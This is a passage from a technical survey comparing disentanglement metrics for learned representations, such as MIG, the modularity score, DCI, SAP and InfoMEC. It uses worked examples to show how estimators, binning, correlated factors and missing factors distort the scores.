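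The rest of the difference comes from what each score divides by. MIG divides by the factor's entropy, so it falls when the code loses information. The modularity score divides by the unit's own largest entry, so the amount of information cancels out. If every entry in the four-unit matrix were a tenth as large, MIG would fall to 0.04 and the modularity score would still be 0.99.

The modularity score responds to a change that doesn't affect MIG. When the 1.2 bits about factor C move from unit 4 to unit 3, MIG stays at 0.40, but unit 3's modularity score falls from 1 to 0.68. Unit 4 becomes pure, but the average still falls from 0.99 to 0.92.

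*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) points out that a code with more informative units than factors can't be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact. For example, if each of four units carries information about exactly one of three factors, at least two units must share a factor. The paper's experiments used twice as many units as factors. On Shapes3D, a dataset of simple rendered scenes, its own model scored 0.95 for modularity and 0.55 for compactness, by measures that the paper introduces. The β-TCVAE scored 0.61 and 0.62, so the choice between the two models would depend on which property matters more.

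### Sine, cosine and the case against compactness

Ridgeway and Mozer's example of an angle shows why they didn't require compactness. Suppose an object has eight equally likely orientations, 45 degrees apart, so its orientation has 3 bits of entropy. One code stores the orientation as a single number from 0 to 7, while another stores its sine and cosine.

The sine takes its highest and lowest values at one orientation each, and each of its other three values at two orientations. Knowing the sine therefore leaves an average uncertainty of 0.75 bits about the orientation, so the sine carries 2.25 bits about it. By symmetry, the cosine also carries 2.25 bits, and the two together determine the orientation. If neither depends on any other factor, both units are perfectly modular. But because their mutual information with the orientation is equal, the gap between them is zero, and the factor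 contributes zero to MIG.

| Code for the orientation | Modularity score | Explicitness | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number, 0 to 7 | 1 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Sine and cosine | 1 | 1 | 0 |

(The modularity scores assume that the data have at least one other factor. The other two columns are for orientation alone.)

The less compact code has higher explicitness because the sine and cosine place the eight orientations on a circle, where a straight line can separate any one from the other seven. On a number line, a single threshold can separate only the lowest or highest value from the rest. Carbonneau and colleagues confirmed the modularity result in their test with four angles and eight units, where the modularity score was 1.0.

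Ridgeway and Mozer also argue that compactness makes training harder. A network that has to find a minimal code has few acceptable solutions and may get stuck on a poor one, while spare units would give it many equivalent solutions.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, want a single unit for each factor. This is a reasonable requirement if people are going to read the units one at a time. When two units encode the sine and cosine of an orientation, a sine of 0.71 could mean either 45 or 135 degrees, so the reader has to know which unit holds the cosine and look at both. Changing the orientation also requires changing both units together. A code could have a hundred units for the same factor and still get a modularity score of 1. Ridgeway and Mozer concede that compactness makes a code easier to interpret, but they question its usefulness for other purposes.

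Higgins and colleagues' 2018 paper on definitions found that all previous approaches agreed on modularity, but that compactness was "a point of disagreement". Their own definition allows a factor to occupy several dimensions. Their example is a small grid world where an object that leaves one edge reappears at the opposite edge, and where the colours also form a cycle. Their ideal code puts each of the three factors on its own circle, which takes six numbers. A network they trained on this world used one unit per factor and lost the cyclic structure.

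### The number of factors

Consider a unit that is equally informative about two factors and carries nothing about the others. One entry besides the largest equals θ_i and the rest are zero, so its deviation is 1/(N − 1) and its score is

1 − 1/(N − 1)

A unit that is equally informative about two factors scores 0.50 when there are three factors in total and 0.95 when there are twenty, though it is equally hard to label in both cases. A unit that is equally informative about *k* out of *N* factors scores 1 − (*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1), so one that mixes five out of twenty factors scores 0.79.

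Adding factors to the list can therefore raise the score without any change in the network. Suppose someone tosses 17 coins for each picture and adds the results to a list of three factors. No unit carries information about the coins, but the unit that mixes two factors now scores 0.95 instead of 0.50. MIG would fall, because each coin adds a factor with a gap of zero. A modularity score is hard to interpret without the number of factors, and scores from datasets with different numbers of factors aren't directly comparable. The problem is worse when a procedure generates a long list of factors automatically, as can happen with robot policies.

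*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* offers a replacement, called InfoModularity, that reduces this effect. It divides each entry by the factor's entropy, computes the largest entry's share of the row's total, and rescales the result so that a unit equally informative about every factor gets 0. A unit that mixes two factors equally then scores (N − 2)/(2(N − 1)), which never reaches one half:

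| Number of factors | Modularity score | InfoModularity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

### Silent units and missing factors

The modularity score is undefined when there is only one factor, because N − 1 is then zero, as Do and Tran point out. It is also undefined for a silent unit, one that carries no information about any factor, because the unit's largest entry is zero. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) gives silent units a score of 0, while InfoModularity leaves out inactive units. For a code with five pure units and five silent ones, the first rule gives a modularity score of 0.5, and leaving out the silent units gives 1.

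In practice the problem is less visible, because mutual information estimated from a finite sample is rarely exactly zero. A silent unit might have estimated entries of 0.004, 0.002 and 0.001 bits. Its score is 0.84, the same as for a unit with entries of 4, 2 and 1 bits, and the two units count equally in the average. Carbonneau and colleagues found that the score was too high even for codes of pure noise, which they attribute to the division by the largest entry. Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score reduces this problem by giving less weight to unimportant units.

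A high score also doesn't show that the code covers all the factors. A code with only unit 1 from the example above would score 1, even though it carries no information about factors B and C. Ridgeway and Mozer wrote that the average over units doesn't show whether the code represents each factor well, and that explicitness is needed to find out. In the one-unit code, the AUC for every value of B and C would be about 0.5.

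### Results on Sprites and small NORB

Ridgeway and Mozer tested their method on two datasets. Sprites contains pictures of video-game characters that vary in seven factors: body, arms, hair, gender, armour, greaves (leg armour) and weapon. Each factor has two to five values, and together they define 672 characters. Small NORB contains photographs of 50 toys from different angles and under different lighting. Ridgeway and Mozer used the type of toy, the camera's elevation (low or high) and the direction the toy faced (left or right) as its three factors, and treated lighting as noise. The codes had 22 units for Sprites and 20 for small NORB.

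Ridgeway and Mozer trained the networks on images grouped by one factor at a time, without identifying the factor. They compared the F-statistic loss with two established embedding losses, the triplet and histogram losses. The F-statistic loss produced the highest modularity on both datasets and the highest explicitness on small NORB. On Sprites, all three losses produced explicitness scores close to the maximum, with no reliable difference between them.

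The Ridgeway and Mozer paper presents these results as bar charts whose modularity axes start at 0.75 or higher. On Sprites, which has seven factors, a code would score 0.83 even if every unit mixed two factors equally. The charts therefore support the ranking of the methods better than they support a claim that any of the codes is nearly pure.

The modularity score has another problem on small NORB because it uses raw bits. The type of toy has an entropy of 5.6 bits and the direction only 1 bit. A unit with 3 bits about the type and the full 1 bit about the direction would score 1 − 1/(9 × 2) = 0.94, even though the toy's direction can be read from it perfectly. Dividing each entry by the factor's entropy, as InfoModularity does, would make this mixing much more obvious.

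Ridgeway and Mozer also trained β-VAEs on Sprites, with β set to 1, 2, 4 and 8. As β rose, modularity improved and explicitness fell. They described this trade-off as previously unreported and as a limitation of the β-VAE. Models trained with the F-statistic loss scored higher on both measures than every β-VAE, even when the only supervision was whether two images showed the same character. They acknowledged that the comparison wasn't quite fair, since the β-VAE learns from images alone. A reviewer objected that the paper left out InfoGAN, which Eastwood and Williams had found to be better disentangled than the β-VAE on almost all their measures.

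Another reviewer, who had seen the same trade-off, suggested that a high β limits how much information the code can hold, so the network stops encoding some factors. The remaining factors are well separated, which keeps modularity high, but the missing ones reduce explicitness. This explanation agrees with Burgess and colleagues' experiment on dSprites, in which a model under a heavy penalty encoded only position. For example, if seven factors have the same number of values and a code represents two of them perfectly and the other five not at all, its explicitness is (2 × 1 + 5 × 0.5)/7 = 0.64, but its modularity score is 1 if silent units are left out.

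The rise in modularity may also be partly due to how the score handles noisy units. Do and Tran report that Ridgeway and Mozer's version of the information matrix usually overestimates the information in these units, because it uses the mean of each unit's bell curve instead of values drawn from the curve. They therefore consider the modularity score inaccurate and unstable. A higher β tends to leave more units noisy, so the overestimate could affect comparisons between values of β.

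Explicitness revealed the trade-off, but later evaluations didn't always include it. Locatello and colleagues used the modularity score in their large comparison of training methods, computing it from 10,000 sampled points with 20 bins per unit. They left out explicitness because they considered modularity the property that corresponds to disentanglement. The modularity score alone can't distinguish a model that separates all the factors from one that has dropped most of them.

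## How scores change with the estimator and the choice of measure

Two of the models that Locatello and colleagues trained on Shapes3D look about equally disentangled when one varies their units one at a time. The first has a MIG of 0.66 and the second 0.33. Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score ranks them in the opposite order, with 0.77 for the first and 0.94 for the second. The second may even look slightly better, because in the first model a unit that should not affect the object's shape changes it a little.

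Differences like this can arise in estimating a table of how strongly each unit relates to each factor, such as the information matrix, or in reducing that table to a single number.

### Estimating mutual information with bins

The worked examples so far took the information matrix as given. In practice, researchers estimate it from a sample of pictures. The most common implementation is the software library that Locatello and colleagues released with their study. It runs 10,000 pictures through the encoder, divides each unit's range into 20 bins of equal width, and counts how often each bin occurs together with each value of a factor. If P stands for the resulting proportions, the estimate is

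I(U; F) = Σ P(b, f) · log₂[P(b, f) / (P(b) P(f))]

summed over all bins *b* and factor values *f*.

The number of bins can change which factors a unit seems to encode. In the toy world of four pictures, size and side are each 0 or 1. Suppose one unit outputs ten times the size plus the side, so its four values are 0, 1, 10 and 11, and the code's only other unit is constant. With 10 bins, each bin is 1.1 wide, so 0 and 1 share a bin, as do 10 and 11, and the unit seems to encode only size. With 20 bins, each value falls into its own bin, which shows that the unit encodes both factors.

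| Bins | Bits about size | Bits about side | Modularity score | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

(The modularity score leaves out the constant unit.)

The choice of bins can also affect the scores of trained networks. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* computed its modularity and compactness scores for three models with several binnings. The scores changed drastically, and there was no clear way to choose a binning. Do and Tran found that a close variant of MIG was low with few bins and levelled off above 200, but the order of the models stayed the same throughout. Rankings by MIG may therefore stay the same when the bins change, but values from papers that used different bins aren't comparable.

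Finer bins require more pictures to estimate mutual information accurately. If the bins were so narrow that each picture fell in its own bin, every unit would appear to determine every factor, even if its output were pure noise. Ordinary estimates have a milder form of this error. For a unit that is independent of a factor with *n* values, 20 bins and *N* pictures give an average estimate of about 19(n − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits instead of zero. With 10,000 pictures, that is 0.05 bits for the 40 rotations in dSprites and 0.007 bits for the six scales. With 1,000 pictures, both errors are roughly ten times as large.

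When Locatello and colleagues computed their scores twice, the rankings were similar with 10,000 pictures but much less stable with 100. Carbonneau and colleagues tested sample size on artificial codes whose units were random weighted sums of the factors. Almost all measures came close to their final values with 1,000 samples, though Ridgeway and Mozer's explicitness score needed more. In a similar test, *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* found that most measures settled with around 10,000 samples.

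### Curved relationships and noise

Stretching a unit's scale unevenly doesn't change its true mutual information with a factor, but it can change an estimate based on equal-width bins. Suppose a factor has four equally likely values and a unit represents them as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With 20 bins, each about 50 wide, the first two values share a bin, and the estimate is 1.5 bits instead of 2. Taking the logarithm of the output before binning brings the estimate back to 2 bits.

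Carbonneau and colleagues studied this effect with codes in which each unit encoded exactly one factor. They gradually bent the relationship between unit and factor from a straight line into a steep tangent curve. Most values then fell into the middle bins, and many scores dropped although the codes remained perfectly disentangled. The 2024 paper repeated the test with six factors. MIG fell, but the modularity score was stable, because when a unit encodes only one factor, binning reduces only the largest entry in its row, and the modularity score divides by that entry.

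A nearest-neighbour estimator avoids fixed bins. For each picture, it finds the distance along the unit's scale to, for example, the third-closest picture with the same factor value. It then counts all the pictures within that distance. The unit is informative about the factor if few of them have a different factor value. With this estimator, MIG held steady over the first 60% of the 2024 paper's test, then declined. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* also uses this estimator, with three neighbours, and reports that the number of neighbours hardly mattered.

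Carbonneau and colleagues built codes with eight factors and eight units, in which each unit was a weighted average of its own factor and random noise. They argue that modularity and compactness should stay high as the noise increases, because no unit encodes a second factor. But MIG and related measures fell quickly, which they attribute to noise pushing values into neighbouring bins.

But much of this fall reflects a real loss of information. When noise makes up a fifth of the average, a unit can carry at most 2.2 bits about its factor, whatever the estimator. Carbonneau and colleagues sorted the factors into ten values, with an entropy of 3.3 bits, so MIG could not exceed 0.66. Chen and colleagues intended MIG to fall when information is missing. The modularity score stayed too high under heavy noise in the first paper but fell gradually to 0 in the second.

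### Means or drawn values

Chen and colleagues computed MIG from each unit's full Gaussian distribution, while Ridgeway and Mozer computed modularity from only the mean. The common implementation uses the mean for both scores.

The difference can be very large for a noisy unit. Suppose its curve is centred on −0.1 for small shapes and 0.1 for large ones, with a variance of 1. The two curves overlap almost completely, so a value drawn from them carries only about 0.007 bits about size. Binning the means instead gives an estimate of a full bit, because equal-width bins that span their range put −0.1 in the first bin and 0.1 in the last.

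Do and Tran consider the calculation with drawn values correct, while Locatello and colleagues defend using the mean because it is the code people use in practice. Each choice suits a different purpose, since the decoder was trained on drawn values and could make little use of this unit, but a classifier that reads the means could recover the size perfectly.

The choice of estimator affects how to read published values. Chen and colleagues' descriptions of codes with a MIG of 0.3 or 0.5 apply to scores computed from the whole curve, and may not fit scores computed from binned means. Some disputes remain with either estimator. Do and Tran computed the modularity score both ways on dSprites, and both versions often ranked ordinary VAEs above FactorVAEs, though they considered FactorVAEs better disentangled.

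### DCI, SAP and the scores based on fixed factors

DCI replaces mutual information with the behaviour of trained predictors. One trains a predictor for each factor, with all the units as inputs, and records how important each unit is to it. This gives an importance matrix with the same layout as the information matrix. For the disentanglement score, each unit's row is turned into shares *p* that add up to 1. With *K* factors, the unit's score is

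D = 1 − H(p) / log₂ K

A unit scores 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The final score averages over units, weighting each by its share of the total importance. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's column, with the number of units in place of *K*, and averages over the factors. Informativeness is the predictors' accuracy. The three scores measure modularity, compactness and explicitness respectively, though a nonlinear predictor allows a looser kind of explicitness than Ridgeway and Mozer's linear one.

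The formulas also work on an information matrix, and Locatello and colleagues computed some hybrid scores this way. The four-unit example from the earlier sections then has these scores:

| Measure | Property | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score | modularity | 0.99 |
| DCI disentanglement | modularity | 0.90 |
| DCI completeness | compactness | 0.72 |
| MIG | compactness | 0.40 |

Even the two measures of modularity differ. A fifth of unit 4's information is about the wrong factor, which lowers its modularity score only to 0.97 but its DCI disentanglement to 0.54.

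DCI scores also depend on the predictor. One option is the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights to zero. Carbonneau and colleagues tested it on codes that stored each factor two or four times. The lasso did not use the extra copies, and completeness was 1.0 in both cases. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, detected the duplication. However, *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* found that their scores were highly sensitive to the maximum depth of the trees. A poorly chosen depth can easily inflate disentanglement and completeness, so one should choose the depth that gives the most accurate predictions. Locatello and colleagues used a related method, gradient-boosted trees, with default settings.

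The separated attribute predictability score (SAP), like MIG, measures compactness. It predicts each factor from one unit at a time, takes the difference between the best and second-best units' results, and averages this difference over factors. For a continuous factor, the result is the share of variance that a linear regression explains. For a discrete factor, it is a classifier's accuracy. Locatello and colleagues used a linear classifier, which can only apply a threshold to a single unit.

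This makes SAP stricter than MIG about how a unit arranges its values. In the "catalogue" code, one unit numbers the four toy pictures and the other is constant. The best threshold on the numbering unit classifies size correctly for three of the four pictures, while the constant unit gives the correct size for two by chance. The accuracy gap is 0.25 for size and also for side, so SAP is 0.25, although MIG is 1. Even the "copy" code, with one unit per factor, has a SAP of only 0.5, because the unit that doesn't encode a given factor still predicts it with 50% accuracy.

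The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores use a classifier to predict which factor stayed fixed in a set of pictures. Both test whether keeping a factor fixed also keeps some part of the code fixed, a property Locatello and colleagues call consistency. They group these two scores with the measures of modularity, but neither reliably gives a low score to a unit that mixes factors.

### How far the measures agree

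Locatello and colleagues computed all these measures for their more than 14,000 models and compared the rankings. Nearly all the measures were strongly correlated on dSprites and two of its variants, one with coloured shapes and one with backgrounds from Munch's *The Scream*. The correlations were mild on the other five datasets. The main exception was the modularity score, which correlated little with the other measures.

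Agreement was strongest between the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores and between MIG and DCI disentanglement. The second result is surprising because MIG tests compactness and DCI disentanglement tests modularity. To find out why, the researchers applied each measure's second stage to the same matrix. MIG, SAP and DCI completeness then agreed strongly with one another and less with DCI disentanglement, as their definitions would suggest. Differences between the estimated matrices had hidden this pattern.

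Measures of modularity and compactness agreed on the VAEs in the study, but they may not agree on other kinds of network. These VAEs tended either to give each factor one unit or to mix several factors across several units, and the measures agree on both kinds of code. They disagree when a code spreads one factor over several units that each encode only that factor, which these VAEs rarely did.

The modularity score's correlation with the other measures varied greatly from one matrix to another. Locatello and colleagues don't explain this, but nearly inactive units are a likely cause. Every model had ten units, and no dataset had more than seven factors. The modularity score gives the spare units full weight, while DCI disentanglement and MIG give them little.

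These disagreements affect which model a researcher would choose. In one test, Locatello and colleagues picked the training method and penalty strength that scored best on one measure, retrained from another random starting point, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. On the same measure and dataset, the retrained model did at least as well as the random one 82% of the time. This fell to 62% on a different measure, and to 53%, close to chance, when the dataset also changed.

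The measures agreed even less in smaller studies. Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of penalty and code size on each of two datasets, and many pairs of measures ranked the models in weakly related or opposite orders. In the 2024 paper's comparison of 45 models on Shapes3D, MIG was negatively correlated with all but one of the other measures.

### The random seed and the need for assumptions

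A model's score also depends on the random seed, the number that determines its starting weights and the order of its training data. Locatello and colleagues measured this by predicting each model's score from its training method and penalty strength. The method alone explained 37% of the variance on average, and the two together explained 59%. They attribute the rest to the seed. For the two scores from 2018, the share left to the seed was:

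| Dataset | MIG | Modularity score |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 29% | 62% |
| dSprites with noisy backgrounds | 71% | 47% |
| Shapes3D | 43% | 52% |
| Small NORB | 11% | 27% |

A comparison that trains each method only once may therefore reveal more about the seeds than about the methods.

The same study contains the theorem, mentioned earlier, that training on pictures alone cannot identify the factors without built-in assumptions. The proof constructs a rival set of factors from at least two independent, continuous ones. It converts each factor to a standard bell curve by matching percentiles, then applies a rotation that mixes all of them. This leaves their joint distribution unchanged because they are independent standard bell curves. Finally, the proof reverses the conversion.

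The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones, but each new factor depends on all of the old ones, so a code that separates one set must mix the other.

### Tests on codes with known answers

The right score for a trained network is unknown, so Carbonneau and colleagues relied mainly on artificial codes. In one test, they started with eight units that encoded one factor each, then gradually mixed the next factor into each unit until every unit was an equal mixture of two factors and every factor was spread over two units.

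The β-VAE score remained perfect. When a factor was fixed, two particular units varied less than the others, and the classifier learned to recognise the pair. MIG and SAP fell to 0, the same score they would give if every unit mixed all eight factors. DCI can distinguish the two cases, because its disentanglement score reaches 0 only when all factors are equally important to a unit. The modularity score can also distinguish them, but it is 0.86 for an equal mixture of two factors out of eight, which is too high to clearly indicate the mixing.

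The 2024 paper tested codes in which each of the three properties was either present or absent. For a code that was compact and explicit but not modular, the modularity score was 0.75, DCI disentanglement was 0.57, and the paper's own modularity measure was 0.43. The paper describes 0.75 as unexpectedly high and suggests that dividing by the largest entry may be the cause. All three values match what the formulas give when one unit carries two of three factors equally and another unit carries the third. The modularity score is 0.5 for the first unit and 1 for the second, averaging 0.75. DCI gives the first unit a lower score than this, and weights it twice as heavily as the second because it carries two factors.

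Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with random forests as the best general measure because it handles nonlinear relationships, needs no bins and scores the three properties separately. However, it was by far the slowest measure they tested, and it needs careful tuning and a fair amount of data. They advise reporting results for each factor as well as the average, because an average can hide a badly encoded factor. Locatello and colleagues also favour DCI's way of combining matrix entries, ideally applied to both an importance matrix and an information matrix.

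### Repairs to the information-based scores

Do and Tran designed JEMMIG to penalize units that mix factors, which MIG can miss. The name stands for "joint entropy minus mutual information gap". If U* is the most informative unit and U° the runner-up,

JEMMIG(F) = H(U*, F) − I(U*; F) + I(U°; F)

where H(U*, F) is the joint entropy of the unit and the factor. The first two terms together equal H(U* | F) + H(F | U*). They add up everything in the unit that isn't about the factor and everything about the factor that the unit misses. Lower values are better, and 0 is perfect.

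For size in the toy world, the copy code has a JEMMIG of 0 and the catalogue code has a JEMMIG of 1 bit, because its first unit also encodes side. Carbonneau and colleagues divide JEMMIG by its maximum, H(F) + log₂ *B* for *B* bins, and subtract the result from 1, so that 1 is the best score. The catalogue code then scores 0.67 with 4 bins and 0.81 with 20.

A weakness of JEMMIG is that its raw value keeps rising with the number of bins. Finer bins reveal more detail in a continuous unit, and JEMMIG counts detail unrelated to the factor as impurity. It also gives better scores to factors with many values. In a FactorVAE trained on dSprites, scale and horizontal position had almost the same normalized gap (0.71 and 0.72). JEMMIG, divided by its maximum, was worse for scale (0.34 against 0.29), because a unit with 100 bins matches the 32 values of position better than the 6 values of scale.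 Do and Tran found that the order of models didn't change with the number of bins, so JEMMIG can still rank models if everyone uses the same number.

*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* addresses several problems with three measures, together called InfoMEC. InfoModularity, described earlier, replaces the modularity score. InfoCompactness applies the same calculation to columns, so, unlike in MIG, a factor copied into four units scores lower than one copied into two. InfoExplicitness is the share of a factor's uncertainty that a linear model removes using all the units. Unlike Ridgeway and Mozer's explicitness, it has a minimum of 0. For continuous units, the paper estimates mutual information with nearest neighbours instead of bins.

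The paper scored the same models with InfoMEC and with DCI. These are averages over four datasets:

| Model | InfoModularity | DCI disentanglement | InfoCompactness | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| The paper's own model | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The two measures of modularity rank the four models in the same order, although their values are far apart. Of the compactness measures, InfoCompactness scores the β-TCVAE highest, while DCI completeness scores the paper's own model highest by a wide margin. Across all the models, the rank correlation was 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and 0.59 for compactness.

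The 2024 paper's alternative is the exclusivity disentanglement index (EDI). It divides a unit's information about a factor by the whole code's information about that factor, and estimates both with a small neural network instead of bins. A unit's exclusivity is its largest ratio minus the root mean square of the others. In the paper's tests, EDI handled noise and curved relationships better than most older measures. It penalizes mixing more heavily than the modularity score, but it still depends on the number of factors. If a unit fully encodes two factors and nothing else, its exclusivity is 0.29 when there are three factors and 0.77 when there are twenty.

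*Fisher Information-based Metrics for Representation Learning* (Do, Le and colleagues, 2025) replaces mutual information with Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of a code changes when a factor changes slightly. For several factors, it is a matrix *F* with one row and one column per factor. A large diagonal entry F_ii means that factor *i* can be estimated precisely from the code. If the factors have variance 1, the explicitness score is 1 minus the average of 1/F_ii. When a unit is an equal mixture of a factor and noise with the same variance, F_ii is 2 and the score is 0.5.

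Their modularity score uses the off-diagonal entries of F, which show whether errors in estimating different factors are correlated. For each factor, the score is 1 minus the largest value of |F_ij| / √(F_ii F_jj). In a version of Carbonneau and colleagues' mixing test, this score fell almost linearly from 1 to 0.5. The older modularity score was still close to 1 when the second factor's weight reached 0.3.

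Do and colleagues also scored the explicitness of two image generators trained on handwritten digits, with the digit as the factor. InfoGAN scored 0.90 and an ordinary GAN 0.28. InfoGAN's ten-valued code alone scored 0.89, so it accounted for nearly all of the difference. The method has to treat the digit as a continuous quantity, so the researchers added a little noise to the labels. They didn't test the modularity score on a trained network.

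The Fisher-information scores are fast because they are computed from the whole code at once, not by comparing every unit with every factor. As a result, they don't measure whether factors line up with units. If two units encode the sum and the difference of two factors, with equal noise in each, the off-diagonal entries of *F* are zero and the modularity score is a perfect 1. Ridgeway and Mozer's score for the same code is 0. The newer score is useful for checking whether a network encodes its factors in separate directions, whether or not those directions match single units, but not for checking whether someone could label the units one by one.

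## Correlated, missing and jointly coded factors

Some misleading scores can't be corrected with more data or a better estimator. The information matrix omits how the factors relate to one another and what information several units carry jointly, so two very different codes can have the same matrix. The small examples in this section use exact probabilities, so their misleading scores are not caused by estimation error.

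### Correlated factors

In the toy world of four pictures, suppose one unit copies size and another copies side. Now suppose 90% of small shapes appear on the left and 90% of large ones on the right. Knowing the size then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the side, so the unit that copies size carries 0.53 bits about side, even though its output depends only on size. MIG falls to 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 and the modularity score to 1 − 0.53² = 0.72.

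| Pictures in which size and side match | MIG | Modularity score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The code is the same in every row. A weak correlation between the factors barely changes the scores, but a strong one makes two pure units look badly mixed.

A mixed code can produce the same matrix. Suppose size and side are independent again. The first unit encodes size and a copy of side that is wrong 10% of the time, and the second encodes side and an equally unreliable copy of size. The entries are again 1 and 0.53 bits, so any formula that uses only the matrix gives this code the same score as the pure one. A correction must also use the relationship between the factors, as the calibration term in Wang and colleagues' scores for robot policies is meant to do.

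Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, measured the effect on a larger scale. They didn't train any networks. They drew factor values at random, usually 1,000 samples of five factors, and computed each code from them by a fixed formula, so any wrong score was the fault of the score. For a code that copied every factor exactly, MIG fell from about 0.8 with independent factors to about 0.2 when the correlation between factors reached 0.99. (It started below 1 because of estimation.)

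Most of their paper concerns a different score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the highest average correlation obtainable by pairing each factor with a different unit. Correlated factors can lower MIG even when each unit encodes a single factor, but they raise MCC when units mix factors. Suppose each of two units is the sum of its own factor and half of the other. The correlation between a unit and its own factor is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. Joshi and colleagues prove that MCC approaches 1 for such mixtures as the factors' correlation approaches 1, so a mixed code can score almost as high as a pure one.

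DCI's disentanglement score separated pure from mixed codes better than MCC did, but it fell almost to zero for even moderately mixed codes. It can also drop sharply when a unit carries faint traces of many factors. Sepliarskaia and colleagues describe a unit with 80% of its importance on one factor and 2% on each of ten others. Its DCI score is 0.60, which they consider far too low. The modularity score would be 0.999 if the same numbers were entries in an information matrix.

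### Networks trained on correlated data

A low score on correlated data can be accurate, because the correlation can also change what a network learns. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of height and foot length. A variational autoencoder generates pictures by sampling each unit's value independently. If one unit controlled height and another foot length, the model would often generate tall people with tiny feet, who are very rare in the data. It would fit the data better with one unit for overall size and another for departures from the usual proportions. Träuble and colleagues prove that when factors are correlated, a model that samples its units independently can match the data perfectly only if it mixes the factors.

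They trained 4,260 models to see whether this happens in practice. In one series, they correlated object size in Shapes3D with viewing angle and trained 180 models at each correlation strength. When the correlation was strong, two units typically encoded both factors jointly. One unit's value changed along the line where size and angle increased together, and the other's changed across that line. Varying either unit changed both size and angle in the generated image, so the mixing was in the network itself.

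Träuble and colleagues measured it with a score for each pair of factors. They treated the importance matrix as a set of links between units and factors, removed the weak links, and recorded the highest threshold at which the two factors were still connected through shared units. A higher value means more entanglement:

| Correlation between size and angle | Size and angle | Typical other pair |
|---|---|---|
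| Strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The effect was smaller on the other two datasets. For rotation and horizontal position in dSprites, the score rose from 0.11 without correlation to 0.17 at the strongest correlation.

The usual scores, computed over all factors, weren't enough to reveal this. Of the 180 models trained on the strongest correlation, even the one with the best DCI score had two units that mixed size and angle. Träuble and colleagues raise the same concern about the 2018 experiment with unevenly distributed head poses, in which Chen and colleagues judged the β-TCVAE by its MIG without studying its code structure in detail.

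Factor labels can undo much of the mixing. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled pictures to fit a linear regression, then replaced the two mixed units with its predictions of size and angle. The pair's score dropped from 0.38 to 0.17. They also trained models on pairs of pictures that differed in only one factor, and these models often had perfect DCI scores, however strong the correlation was.

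When every combination of factors can be generated, scoring the trained network on new pictures in which the factors vary independently separates real mixing from a false alarm. A mixed unit will still carry some information about the angle, but a unit that copies size will carry none.

### Missing factors

Suppose a dataset has five independent factors and all ten units of a code copy the first one. The modularity score is 1 because each unit has information about only one factor, although the code contains nothing about the other four. MIG is 0. Removing nine of the ten copies leaves the modularity score at 1 but raises MIG to 0.2, because one factor in five now has a perfect gap. Explicitness is 0.6 for both codes if all factors have the same number of values.

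Like the modularity score, DCI's disentanglement score does not penalize missing factors. It weights each unit by its importance for predicting the factors, and a factor that no unit predicts adds nothing to any unit's importance. Joshi and colleagues prove that if the remaining factors are perfectly copied, both disentanglement and completeness approach 1 as the sample grows, no matter how many factors are missing. Their measurements are harder to interpret, because one summary gives a perfect disentanglement score with nine of ten factors lost, while another passage describes a steady decline. Sepliarskaia and colleagues give a similar example with two factors. The first unit predicts only the first factor, with an importance of 1. The second unit has importances of only 0.01 and 0.09, so the second factor is barely represented, but the disentanglement score is still 0.96.

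MCC also fails here because it scores only matched pairs. A code whose only unit copies one of ten factors gets a perfect score of 1.

A code can omit a factor without losing information. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit with four measured factors: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and voltage is current times resistance, so a code that records only temperature and current is enough to work out all four. Joshi and colleagues want a score to be 1 whenever a code recovers all the factors that can vary freely, and lower otherwise.

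MIG doesn't meet this requirement. Let A and B be independent fair coin tosses, and let a third factor be A XOR B, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. A code that copies A and B determines all three factors, but neither unit alone carries any information about the third, so MIG is only 2/3. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, no score could detect that a factor was redundant when it depended on two others jointly.

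They report that MIG also fell when the omitted factor depended on just one other factor. The formula gives the opposite result when mutual information is computed exactly. If the third factor is A under another name, the two-unit code has a MIG of 1, and adding a third unit for the renamed factor lowers it to 1/3. The decline they measured therefore probably came from the way mutual information was estimated.

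### More units than factors

Suppose size and side are independent again, and the copy code has a third unit that outputs their sum. The first two units still encode size and side perfectly, and a reader could ignore the third. But the third unit carries 0.5 bits about each factor, which lowers MIG to 0.5 and the modularity score to 0.67. With eight such units instead of one, MIG stays at 0.5 and the modularity score drops to 0.2.

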